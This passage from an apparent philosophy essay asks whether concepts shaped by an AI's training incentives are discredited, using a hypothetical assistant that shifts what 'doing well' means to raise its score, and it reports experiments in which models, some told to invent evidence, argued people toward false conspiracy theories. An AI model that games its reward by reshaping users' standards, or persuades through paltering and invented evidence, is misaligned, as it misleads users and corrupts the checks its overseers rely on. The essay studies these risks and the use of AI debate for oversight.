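(0.98 × 0.9) / (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.77

| What Ana learns | Probability that the new concept is better |
|---|---|
| A candid source offers a strong argument | 0.80 |
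| The assistant offers a strong argument | 0.52 |
| The assistant offers only weak arguments | 0.17 |
| The assistant offers a strong argument, and an independent search finds no serious objection | 0.77 |
| The assistant offers a strong argument, and an independent search finds a serious objection | 0.13 |

The search nearly restores the confidence that a candid source would have given her. But without the assistant's argument, the search would still have raised her confidence from even odds to 0.75. The argument adds only 0.02, so the independent support is what rescues the concept.

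Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the search and the assistant's argument are independent, given whether the concept is better. For example, if the new concept is worse, the searchers are assumed to be just as likely to find an objection whether or not the assistant has found a strong argument for it. The assumption could fail if the searchers asked the assistant for objections. They might then find nothing with probability 0.95 if the concept was better and 0.90 if it wasn't, which would leave Ana's probability that the concept is better at 0.53.

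It could also fail when nobody consults the assistant. The bad concepts that are easiest to argue for may be the ones whose faults are hard for anyone to find. If the searchers missed those faults with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, Ana would end at 0.62.

### Checking the argument itself

So far Ana has considered only that the assistant produced an apparently strong argument. The defender will say that she should check the argument step by step. If she does, she also learns about its content, and the calculation changes.

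How much her confidence in the new concept should change depends on how likely the argument would be to survive her check if that concept were worse. Suppose an argument for a better concept survives with probability 0.9 and an argument for a worse one with probability 0.2, because the assistant usually had to cheat somewhere to make it. If the argument survives, the probability that the new concept is better rises from 0.52 to 0.83. If no argument for a worse concept could survive, the probability would rise to 1 and the source would not matter, which is the ideal case in which argument screens off authority.

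The argument about presumption falls somewhat short of that ideal, because its point about respect holds even if the new concept is worse on balance. The argument might therefore survive a careful check with probability 0.9 if the concept is better and 0.8 if it isn't, which would raise Ana's probability that the concept is better to only 0.55. Most arguments about concepts likewise give one consideration that people have to weigh against others, and people learn little about the others by checking that one.

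### What the assistant left out

The argument about presumption leaves out the objection that people adapt to bad conditions, so Ana won't find it there however carefully she reads. Does an objection she has never heard count against her?

Some epistemologists think that evidence a person doesn't have can take away her justification. They appeal to Gilbert Harman's 1973 thought experiments, which seem to show that such evidence can at least take away knowledge. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, replies that Harman regarded his examples as Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. So on Harman's view, the person would still be justified. Ana might likewise be justified in using the new concept as long as she has no idea that anything is missing.

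This doesn't help her much once she learns about the score. She still doesn't know what the missing objections are, but she now has evidence that the assistant would have left them out. The numbered argument is about people in her position.

The critic can also take this complaint too far. Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows a dispute well probably knows the best arguments on her own side, so a one-sided speech gives her no reason to suppose there are more. An older neighbour who remembers why people used to worry about those who had gone quiet already knows about adaptation, so she misses little when the assistant leaves it out. She still has to answer the point about presumption. A younger neighbour who has only ever heard the assistant's side should be much more careful. The same argument can therefore raise the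 first neighbour's confidence more than the second's, without either of them reasoning badly.

### Moving people with reasons

The defender may say that this is too pessimistic, because ordinary listeners can usually recognize a bad argument. Two sets of experiments from 2026, both using conspiracy theories, are relevant to this objection.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in these theories. In their two experiments, 2,193 American adults each named a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, GPT-4 gave participants reasons and evidence against their theory, and average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

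Other participants had conversations that lacked one feature of the original. Confidence fell about as much when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or told the AI to inform rather than persuade. The only change that made a large difference was having the AI persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It then told more stories, and confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant reduced confidence by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, by 1.4. The first experiment could have missed modest differences, but it is fairly good evidence that facts and arguments cause most of the fall in confidence.

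This suggests that AI can produce many people like Ana, whom an argument really did persuade. But when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, confidence still fell by 9.1 points, which wasn't detectably less than without the warning. Perhaps participants rightly thought that good evidence is good whoever offers it, but the result would look the same if they had made no allowance for the source.

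The other experiments make the second explanation more worrying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

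| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

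In the first two studies, the AI moved people towards a theory about as far as it moved them away from one. Participants in both studies rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. But when the researchers pooled all four studies and left out conversations where the AI hadn't argued as instructed, participants rated the arguments against the theory as stronger. Costello and colleagues describe the persuasion as truth-blind from the listener's side, because people can't check facts mid-conversation.

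Someone can therefore be moved by reasons without being sensitive to truth. Each participant may have responded sensibly to what she heard, but whether she ended up more or less convinced depended largely on a random assignment that had nothing to do with whether her theory was true. To find out whether her belief is sensitive to truth, we have to look at how the considerations reached her as well as how she handled them.

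The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely to cause a very large change in belief. In the first study, 16 per cent of participants who heard them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for a theory. Telling the model to argue accurately made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, partly because in 14.8 per cent of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When the researchers followed the misleading conversation with one that rebutted its false claims, belief fell below where it had started. That second conversation resembles the independent search for objections, except that it was set up to rebut falsehoods, whereas real searchers would have to find the faults themselves.

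A rule against false statements also wouldn't stop all misleading persuasion. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies. The AI could do this by stressing suggestive facts and omitting their context, which is called paltering.

The fourth study compared newer models, which were told they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who said they would probably publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points when Claude,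 Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

People may thus be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants were wary of sharing something that might be false. Such caution would slow the spread of a false rumour, but it might not slow the spread of a concept, because someone who says the night worker is "doing well" in the new sense need not be saying anything false.

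These experiments all measured beliefs, and none tested whether an AI can argue people into a new concept. This gap limits the reassuring results most, because checking facts doesn't expose a bad concept. An instruction to argue accurately would hardly restrain the assistant, since it can make the argument about presumption without false claims.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral questions, and many involved conflicts between norms, such as keeping a promise and obeying the law. They recorded which side each of four models consistently took, then had the models argue both sides before another model acting as judge. The models won more often when they defended the side they had taken. Yet when a further model compared the arguments directly,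 it rated those that models had given against their own side as better, especially for clarity and relevance. All the judges in the study were AI models, but if the same held for human readers, they could not treat the quality of an argument about a concept as a sign that even the AI that wrote it would take that side.

### Debate between AIs

A one-sided source can be balanced by adding a source on the other side. Yudkowsky notes that courts work on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them the two have a motive to present all the evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but many real questions have more.

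AI safety researchers have proposed the same arrangement for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 human judgements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange, and chose again. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

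Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could question it, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. We would expect this from the calculation about filtered arguments, since an adviser with an assigned answer is a clever arguer. Combining several judges' answers by a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve it.

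These gains are modest. More than two in five judges still chose the false statement after a debate, on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also report that earlier results were mixed, and that in one study debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI may well be better at this on factual questions, but it is less clear that it knows better than the users which concept of wellbeing meets their needs.

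AI judges did worse than human ones. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but gave most of the other models no clear benefit, and the accuracy of one small model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also let panels of AI judges confer. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer switched to a wrong one 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, the lone judge was more likely to switch when wrong than when right. This suggests that a panel should include judges who think differently from one another, and they would be hard to find in a community where everyone talks to the same assistant.

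Debate would also do little for Ana if both debaters were copies of the assistant. The copy attacking the new usage would have had the same training, which rewarded replies that made the usage more acceptable, so its objections might well be weak. That would leave her at roughly 0.53, where she was when the searchers asked the assistant for help, so she needs an opponent that gains nothing from the new usage.

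### When the change alters the standards

Even people who look for objections thoroughly and without the assistant's help may judge what they find by the new concept. A searcher may point to the 200 people who have stopped mentioning their troubles. Under the old concept this is a serious objection to the new usage, but under the new one those people are doing well. Even honest searchers would then find "no serious objection" with probability 0.9 whether the new concept was better or worse, so Ana's probability would stay at 0.52.

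This is why support for the change has to be independent of the concept as well as of the source. The searchers can partly achieve this by describing the 200 people without the disputed word, asking how often each of them sees anyone and whether they would like a visit. But someone must then decide which answers matter, and the assistant may also have loosened the words people use to decide that, such as "need" and "serious".

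Longworth's paper contains an objection to asking for independence at all. He takes an example from the historian Eric Hobsbawm about a community in the Peruvian Andes that has disputed the ownership of some pastures since the sixteenth century. In each generation, older men have taken boys up to the pastures and shown them the boundaries of the lost land. The community may know that the land is theirs even if an outside historian can find no evidence for it apart from their testimony. Longworth concludes that some reasons for a view may be available only to people who already hold it, so we shouldn't assume that a belief is discredited whenever an account of its history fails to vindicate it.

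A woman who has used the new concept for years may now see how condescending the old talk about other people's lives was, though she never noticed when she talked that way herself. If she could only have seen this after the change, requiring independent support seems to exclude a real reason.

She may be right, which is consistent with premise 3. But her position is worse than the Andean community's, because she has specific evidence that the assistant would have made the new usage feel natural whether or not it was any good. Bob, whom an AI turned into a conspiracy theorist, also thinks he now sees what he used to miss. To distinguish her case from his, she could try to explain the condescension to someone who still uses the old concept. If that person comes to see it, then people can recognize the reason without already using the new concept, and it can count as independent support. If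 nobody who uses the old concept ever sees it, she may still be right, but she can't tell whether she is.

That kind of conversation requires the two people to share an aim. Longworth quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who said that liberal ideas had won against the old regime in Europe, but "not necessarily as having won an argument". To have won an argument, the liberals would have needed to share some aim with the old regime's defenders that liberal ideas served better, and Williams doubted that they shared one until late in the process. In the wellbeing example, speakers of both kinds still want to know which of their neighbours could do with a visit, so each can try to show the other that one concept is better for finding out. If the assistant had changed that aim as well, so that people no longer cared who was lonely as long as nobody complained, the new usage could prevail without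 having won an argument.

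## When an origin counts in a concept's favour

Some origins give people a reason to trust a concept more. Suppose the fishermen of a village have a word for a certain kind of cloud, and stay in harbour whenever they see one. A visitor may not understand why they distinguish that cloud from others. But if she learns that the village settled on the word over generations of fishing, she has reason to take the distinction seriously, because crews who sorted clouds badly would have lost boats.

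An account like this is a vindicatory genealogy, an explanation of a concept's origin that gives us reason to keep the concept. It bears on premise 2 of the debunking argument, that the fact that a concept serves the assistant's goals is no sign that it is better than the one it replaced. The fishermen's goal of getting home alive favours better concepts, and an AI's goal could do the same.

### Knowledge and truthfulness

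The standard example is Edward Craig's 1990 account of knowledge. Philosophers had spent decades proposing increasingly complicated definitions, and Craig asked instead what the concept does for the people who use it. *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer* (Prescott-Couch, 2024) explains that Craig imagined a small, cooperative community whose members can talk but have no concept of knowledge. They need true beliefs about their surroundings, and each has seen things the others have not. A man who wants to cross the river, for example, has to work out whom to ask about the ford. The community would therefore introduce a concept for picking out good informants, which Craig thought would be much like our concept of knowledge.

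If he is right, saying that someone knows whether the ford is passable amounts to recommending her as a person to ask. We too depend on one another for information, so we have a reason to keep the concept of knowledge.

In 2002 Bernard Williams gave a similar account of two virtues of truthfulness, Accuracy (roughly, taking care to get things right) and Sincerity (a disposition to tell others the truth). He also began with small groups of people who need to communicate and cooperate, and argued that they would develop virtues with the same functions as ours.

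People who told the truth only when it benefited them would be unreliable whenever it didn't, so a group gets the full benefit of sincerity only if its members value it for its own sake. A practice is self-effacing if, like sincerity, it works only when its participants mostly aren't thinking about what it is useful for.

Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, calls such accounts pragmatic genealogies. He compares them to the work of an archaeologist who finds a puzzling object and tries to discover its point by reconstructing the lives of its users. Most pragmatic genealogists want to defend a concept, so they trace it to people's real needs. But the method can count against a concept, as it does in his example of chastity.

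### Whether confidence survives disclosure

Williams proposed to tell these results apart by asking whether people who understand where a concept came from can stay confident in it. His example was David Hume's account of justice, by which Hume mainly meant respect for property and promises. Hume thought that justice arose because people of limited generosity would otherwise fight over scarce goods. According to Williams, someone who accepts this account can respect justice about as much as before, and may respect it more if they had suspected that justice must be either other-worldly or nothing at all.

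The new concept of wellbeing would fail this test for many of its users. If the company published the whole history of the new usage, anyone who had accepted it only because everyone else did should lose confidence in it.

People's actual reactions to such news are an unreliable guide. Some might dismiss it because the assistant had already influenced how they judge news about AI. Others might drop a good concept because they dislike machines. The test therefore has to be whether confidence would reasonably survive. This makes it less informative than it first appears, because we need some other way to decide which reactions are reasonable.

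Knowing a concept's origin can help identify whether the concept depends on concealment. Prescott-Couch notes that Queloz distinguishes self-effacing practices from ones that work only if the people involved don't know what they are for. Parents might keep small children away from a river by telling them a monster lives in it. Once the children learn why their parents said this, they may still avoid the river, but they no longer need the story. Sincerity doesn't depend on concealment, because people can learn why groups need it and go on being sincere.

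The new concept of wellbeing may be more like the monster. If the panel learned that the extra points came from its own change of standard, it might well return to the old standard, and the score would fall. So if a company is reluctant to publish a concept's history, outsiders have some reason to think that people would abandon the concept if they knew that history, although the company might only be protecting trade secrets.

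The test also depends on how much people learn about the concept's origin. The company could truthfully announce that the new usage "grew out of millions of conversations about people's lives", which would make the change sound justified. But people also need to know what the assistant would have promoted if the stricter concept had been the better one.

### Good reasons and lasting needs

An origin can support a concept because people adopted it for good reasons, or because it met a need that its users still have.

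Longworth examines two versions of the idea that good reasons vindicate a belief. In work published in 2000, Williams held that a change of outlook is vindicated if people on both sides of it have reason to recognize it as an improvement. The philosopher David Wiggins wanted more than this, namely an explanation on which people came to hold a belief because, once they understood the question, there was nothing else for them to think. For example, a child who understands addition comes to believe that seven and five make twelve because no other answer is available.

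Concepts can have a similar history. Suppose doctors used to sort fevers by how long they lasted, then began to sort them by cause because patients whose fevers had the same cause responded to the same treatment. Doctors who used the old categories also wanted their patients to recover, so they had reason to consider the new categories an improvement.

The needs a concept serves can vindicate it even if nobody adopted it to meet those needs. A village might have picked up its word for a certain kind of cloud by accident and kept it because it helped boats get home. Descendants who still go out in boats have reason to keep the word, even if none of them can explain what is special about that cloud.

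The new concept of wellbeing might have had either kind of history. Perhaps people adopted it after discussing, with friends who had nothing to gain, whether it is presumptuous to overrule a contented person. Or perhaps nobody thought about it, but it stopped neighbours from quarrelling over how everyone else should live, and the quarrels would resume without it. A critic has to rule out both histories before saying that the origin gives the concept no support.

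She also can't treat the lack of a vindication as evidence against the concept. Longworth points out that if a belief is vindicated by the reasons people had for adopting it, we can ask what vindicates their belief in those reasons. Either this continues forever and nothing is fully vindicated, or some beliefs are in good standing without this kind of vindication. So the debunking argument needs positive evidence that the cause of a change was insensitive to the concept's merits.

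### Questionable concepts

A concept's history can make people notice that they could have thought differently, without vindicating or discrediting the concept. Ratcliffe's typology separates this milder effect from debunking.

| What the history is about | It weakens its target | It supports its target |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Debunking | Vindicatory |
| The background that makes those beliefs possible | Problematising | Rationalising |

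The background is whatever people must take for granted to form beliefs about a subject, and it often includes concepts. Problematising genealogies, such as Michel Foucault's history of sexuality, show that a way of thinking people took to be inevitable could have developed differently. Rationalising genealogies bring out norms already implicit in a practice; "rationalising" here does not mean making excuses.

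The rows overlap. Ratcliffe counts Craig's account of knowledge as vindicatory and Queloz's work as rationalising, although both explain concepts by the needs they meet. Ratcliffe accepts that some genealogies cross the boundaries and uses the typology as a guide to the literature.

A problematising history of "doing well" would show that the phrase used to mean something else and could do so again. Learning this might make someone who grew up with the new usage wonder what the old one was good for, but it would not by itself give her a reason to abandon the new one. Ratcliffe makes the same point about having grown up in a liberal household. That was an accident of birth, but it isn't clear why that alone should change anyone's attitude to liberal political theory.

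Some philosophers conclude that problematising is neutral. Ratcliffe disagrees, because shaking people's confidence in a way of thinking is one way of undermining it. Still, people who find a concept questionable should look at the alternatives but can keep using it in the meantime, whereas people who find it discredited should stop relying on it until they have independent support.

This difference matters for how researchers should describe the changes they find. Suppose a study showed that AI had changed what people count as doing well, but found no sign that the change served any system's goals. The concept would then be questionable, but the study would not have discredited it.

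### What a need leaves open

One objection to vindication by needs is that a need can explain why people have a concept without justifying it. Prescott-Couch imagines a community that believes praying to Jesus Christ is valuable in itself. The belief fits well with everything else its members think, and without it they would be selfish, quarrelsome and miserable. Williams held that something has intrinsic value if people can coherently treat it as valuable in itself and more or less have to do so to meet basic human needs. Prescott-Couch finds this hard to accept for prayer, whose value seems to depend on whether Jesus Christ exists.

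The new concept of wellbeing could likewise comfort people, and even help keep the peace, while resting on the false assumption that people who report no complaints need no help.

Prescott-Couch also argues that a need may support having some concept without supporting the one people actually have. Hume's story explains why a society needs shared rules about property. But almost any shared rules would reduce fighting, so we learn little from the story about which rules are just. Similarly, if neighbours only needed to agree about who was doing well, the old and new usages would serve equally well. But they also need to find the people who could do with a visit, and a poor standard would send visitors to the wrong houses. Needs can therefore favour one concept over another, but only if we describe them in enough detail.

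Another difficulty is that Craig's community never existed. Prescott-Couch observes that an imagined community doesn't give us an origin, so we can't use one to judge the concept. A concept may meet a need that played no part in producing it. The need explains the concept only if some person or institution responded to that need.

Smyth (2023) argues in *Purity and Practical Reason* that imagined histories can mislead us about our reasons. Hunting in modern Western societies doesn't serve to keep people fed, because most people there have other ways to get food. But it could seem to if we imagined people with no other reliable source of food, who would take up hunting to avoid starving. In general terms, our situation matches theirs, because we also need food, live in groups, make tools and mostly live within reach of wild animals.

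Queloz replies that a pragmatic genealogy relies on very general facts about human life, which are likely to hold in any particular society. Smyth answers that almost any two situations look alike if we describe them generally enough. He proposes that we describe our own situation in as much detail as it took to make the practice likely in the imagined one. For example, if scarcity made hunting likely in the imagined situation, scarcity has to be present in ours too.

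In his most striking example, two hundred elves have skin of five different colours. They keep running short of supplies because they take turns at every job and nobody becomes skilled at anything. They then decide to assign jobs by skin colour, and they prosper. Humans also vary in skin colour and need to divide their work. If we reasoned as pragmatic genealogists do, we would have to conclude that racial concepts exist to divide labour and that we have reason to be grateful for them.

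Smyth finds this conclusion silly and offensive, and he thinks we know it is wrong because historians and philosophers have studied where racial concepts came from. Charles Mills argued that these concepts gave Europeans a rationalization for slavery and colonial rule, which were profitable. Nobody had to plan this, since slave traders could sincerely believe what they said about Africans and the belief could still have spread because it suited their economic interests. An AI's incentive can shape a concept in much the same way, without anyone planning it.

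Someone could easily invent a history that supports the new concept of wellbeing but doesn't fit the wellbeing example. In this history, a village of busybodies constantly tell one another that their lives are going badly. Exhausted, they agree that each person's word about her own life is final. We have busybodies too, so we have reason to adopt the same rule. But in the wellbeing example, the night worker's trouble was that nobody came to see him, and people adopted the new usage because a score went up.

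Smyth concludes that philosophers should study the actual history of concepts rather than imaginary histories. Queloz would probably answer that a simple model helps us see what to look for in the actual history. Even if he is right, we can learn only from that history whether an AI's incentive favoured better concepts. Investigators of an AI may also have better evidence than historians usually do. Smyth cites the philosopher Jon Elster's demand that anyone who explains a practice by its benefits must show the mechanism through which the benefits sustain it. For a trained system, the scoring rule and training records can supply part of that mechanism.

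A concept can also meet some people's needs at the expense of others. Smyth grants that a society may need property rights to keep the peace. But where the law treats some people as property, an enslaved person might meet more of their basic needs in the disorder Hume feared than under that law. They might still have a slight reason to value the stability property brings, but Smyth thinks a reason they could ignore without being irrational hardly vindicates the concept. The lonely man could likewise reject a vindication of the new usage that rested on the contented woman's needs.

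### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from the results of games it played against itself. A chess concept sorts positions in a way that helps a player choose a move, for example by whether the king is exposed.

In AlphaZero's case, the origin of a concept can support it. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the program never saw a human game, and nothing in its objective encouraged it to play like a human. Even so, the researchers could predict many human chess concepts fairly accurately from the activity of its network. This supports the human concepts somewhat, because two very different learners seem to have arrived at the same distinctions independently. The support would be stronger if we knew that the network used these concepts to choose its moves, since a network can contain information that has little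 influence on what it does.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched the network's internal representations without deciding in advance which concepts to look for, and kept those that seemed both new to human chess and teachable. For each one they collected prototypes, which are chess puzzles with solutions that illustrate the concept.

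Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to solve puzzles, studied examples of the concepts, and tried to solve puzzles again. All four did better the second time. The researchers call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

Four players are too few to show how much grandmasters in general would benefit, and concepts that help a world champion might not help a club player. Solving puzzles is also different from winning games.

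The scoring raises a further problem. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), measured improvement by how often a player's moves agreed with AlphaZero's. Taken alone, this measure resembles the wellbeing example, where the assistant does better when people come to agree with it. If the researchers had extracted concepts from a program that played badly, the four players might have learned to agree with that program too.

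The difference is that we have independent evidence that AlphaZero's moves are good. It plays far better than any human, and the rules of chess determine who has won. A sceptical grandmaster could also try a new concept in her own games and see whether she won more often. The study shows that people can learn the concepts, and AlphaZero's record gives them a reason to do so.

### When reward and merit coincide

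The chess concepts and the new concept of wellbeing both came from AI systems trained to get a high score, but their origins differ in ways that matter for premise 2.

| | Chess concepts | New concept of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is rewarded for | Winning games | The number of people the panel picks |
| What counts as success | Checkmate, under fixed rules | Whatever the community now means by "wellbeing" |
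| What the system gains if people adopt the concept | Nothing | A higher score |
| What happens if the concept is bad | The system tends to lose games | The score can rise anyway |
| How people can check the concept | By playing | By deciding what matters in a life |

The row about bad concepts is decisive. A way of sorting positions that regularly led to weak moves would make AlphaZero lose games, so training would tend to remove it. A bad concept of wellbeing doesn't hurt the assistant's results in this way, because the assistant can persuade the people who judge it to adopt that concept.

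An AI's incentive supports a concept, then, when the system is rewarded for the same thing that makes the concept good. Probabilities make this more exact. Premise 2 says in effect that a concept is just as likely to serve the AI's goals if it is worse than the old concept as if it is better:

P(serves the goals | better) = P(serves the goals | worse)

Consider the probability that a concept would serve the AI's goals if it were better, and the probability that it would if it were not. If the two are equal, learning that the concept serves those goals leaves our opinion of it unchanged. Suppose we start with even odds that the concept is better. For a chess concept, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, and learning that it helped AlphaZero win would raise our confidence that it is better to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. For a change in the meaning of "wellbeing", both might be 0.5, because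 any looser usage raises the score and a better concept is as likely to be stricter as looser. Our confidence would stay at 0.50. If we also had reason to think that most of the better concepts were stricter, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.6, and our confidence would fall to 0.33.

These figures are invented, but they show that whether premise 2 is true depends on the particular reward and the kind of concept, so a critic can't establish it for all AI systems at once. It could even be false of one chess program and true of another. If a company rewarded a chess tutor for how much pupils enjoyed its lessons, the tutor might favour concepts that make the game feel easy. The concepts would still be about chess, but their success with pupils would be much weaker evidence that they help anyone win.

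A reward can also favour concepts that are good for the AI but bad for people. AlphaZero examines many positions before it moves. A concept might lead it into a promising but dangerous attack that it can calculate accurately, while a human who followed the same idea would blunder a few moves later. People's needs depend on their capacities as well as their aims, so AlphaZero's success is better evidence that a concept suits AlphaZero than that it suits a grandmaster. This is another reason to test the concepts in human games.

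AlphaZero had no stake in human opinion, but the researchers who chose which of its concepts to teach the grandmasters wanted the teaching to work. If they had chosen only the most surprising concepts, they might have favoured showy ideas over useful ones. Still, they were choosing among concepts that had already developed in a system trained to win.

### A reward that is only partly right

Most rewards probably lie between these cases. For example, people often approve of an AI's reply because it is useful, and sometimes because it flatters them, so training on their approval favours both usefulness and flattery.

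To see what a mixed reward does to a concept, suppose the company abandons the panel and scores its assistant by how few of its users go into hospital. The assistant begins to use "running thin" to describe people who sleep badly, see few others and have nobody to call in an emergency, though they may not complain. Users adopt the phrase and conclude that neighbours should look in on anyone who is running thin, and that people who are running thin should rest at home and avoid the strain of going to hospital.

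Over the next year, hospital admissions among 1,000 users fall from 100 to 70. Doctors who review the cases find that 20 of the 30 people who would otherwise have been admitted stayed well because a neighbour brought meals or noticed a problem early. The other 10 were seriously ill and should have gone to hospital. The assistant's score improves by the same amount for each of the 30.

A critic can judge the concept more clearly by separating how it sorts people from the conclusions people draw about them. The assistant could prevent illness through neighbours' visits only if the phrase picked out people who were likely to become ill, since visits to people chosen at random would have prevented much less. The phrase's success is therefore evidence that it sorts people well and that visiting them helps. The advice to stay at home would have reduced admissions whether or not it was good for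 anyone, so its success is no evidence in its favour.

A good way of sorting people might serve the assistant's goal with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.2. If we started at even odds that the sorting was good, learning that it served the goal would raise our confidence in it to 0.82. The advice to stay at home might serve the goal with probability 0.9 whether it was good or bad, so learning that it did would leave our confidence at 0.50 before anyone had looked at the doctors' review.

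The users can keep the phrase and the visits but drop the advice. If nothing else changes, admissions will rise from 70 to 80, and the assistant's score will get worse while its users get better care.

If they have no doctors' review to show them which part to drop, the company could train a second copy of the assistant on a score that counts serious illness both at home and in hospital. If the second copy also described the same people as running thin but never encouraged them to stay at home, this would suggest that only the advice succeeded because of the gap between admissions and health. The comparison would be less informative if the new score also differed from health, for example because it missed illnesses that people didn't report.

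The overlap between reward and merit can also shrink over time. At first, many lonely people would stay well if someone visited them. Once neighbours visit nearly all of them, the assistant can't reduce admissions much further by encouraging visits, but it can still discourage ill people from going to hospital. If training continues, "running thin" may come to include anyone who is thinking of calling an ambulance. People who learned the phrase in the first year would then have better reason to trust it than people who learned it in the third, even though the company never changed the score.

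## Whether the argument would discredit every concept we have

According to the overgeneralisation objection, the debunking argument discredits either nearly all our concepts or none of them. A hospital score can change what people mean by a phrase like "running thin", but other interests shape words too. Employers have had an interest in what people mean by "lazy", priests in what they mean by "sin" and landowners in what they mean by "property". If an interested origin discredits a concept, it discredits most of ours, including those a critic of the assistant needs to state her case. She might exempt the human concepts because people have since found good reasons for them. But people have found a reason for the new concept of wellbeing too, so she must also exempt that.

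The critic can partly answer this objection. Her argument applies only where there is evidence of an interest that would have caused the change whether or not the new concept was better, and we have no such evidence for most old words. For some changes that humans made, though, we know a good deal about who wanted them and why.

### Persuasive definition and redescription

In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep most of its emotional force, and so redirect people's attitudes. He imagined a community where "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts, and had become a term of praise. Someone who cares more about imagination then announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping that people will transfer their admiration from the well-read to the imaginative.

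"Doing well" changed in much the same way. People still used the phrase to express approval, but they applied it to anyone who reported no complaint. But the assistant never announced a definition, whereas someone who talks about "true culture" at least alerts his listeners that he is proposing something, so they can argue with him.

In redescription, a speaker replaces one description of an action with another that fits the facts about as well but suggests a different moral judgement. Srinivasan takes the idea from Quentin Skinner, who found it in ancient handbooks of rhetoric. Nietzsche satirised the technique by imagining a workshop for making ideals, where people rename the inability to take revenge "goodness" and cowardice "patience". The assistant would be using it if it called a man who had given up complaining "resilient".

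People also use these techniques for good causes. Srinivasan mentions the feminist campaign to make marital rape a conceptual possibility, which asked people to apply the word "rape" to forced sex within marriage. The campaigners wanted this change because it would help women, and protecting women from forced sex is also much of what makes the concept good. Their interest therefore counts, if anything, in favour of the concept.

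The critic can accept this, because she objects only when a worse concept would have served the same interests just as well. Human concepts that seem to have originated in this way, and that most people still accept, are a problem for her argument.

### How doctors redefined death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person was dead when the heart and lungs had stopped for good. Mechanical ventilators then began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains no longer worked. De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, describes a patient whom the Boston neurologist Robert Schwab examined in 1954. The patient had no reflexes, did not breathe unaided and showed no electrical brain activity. The doctors judged the patient dead, although the heart was still beating, and turned off the respirator. In 1959 two French doctors, Mollaret and Goulon, described such patients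 but hesitated to call them dead. They named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for recognising this state, which soon became known as brain death. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher led the committee, whose members included Schwab and the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray. The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, breathing or reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity served as further confirmation.

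The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new definition, and De Georgia notes that it offered no others. Permanently unconscious patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on people who needed the beds, and obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Neither reason bears on whether these patients were dead, because hospitals would have needed the beds and surgeons the organs even if the patients had been alive.

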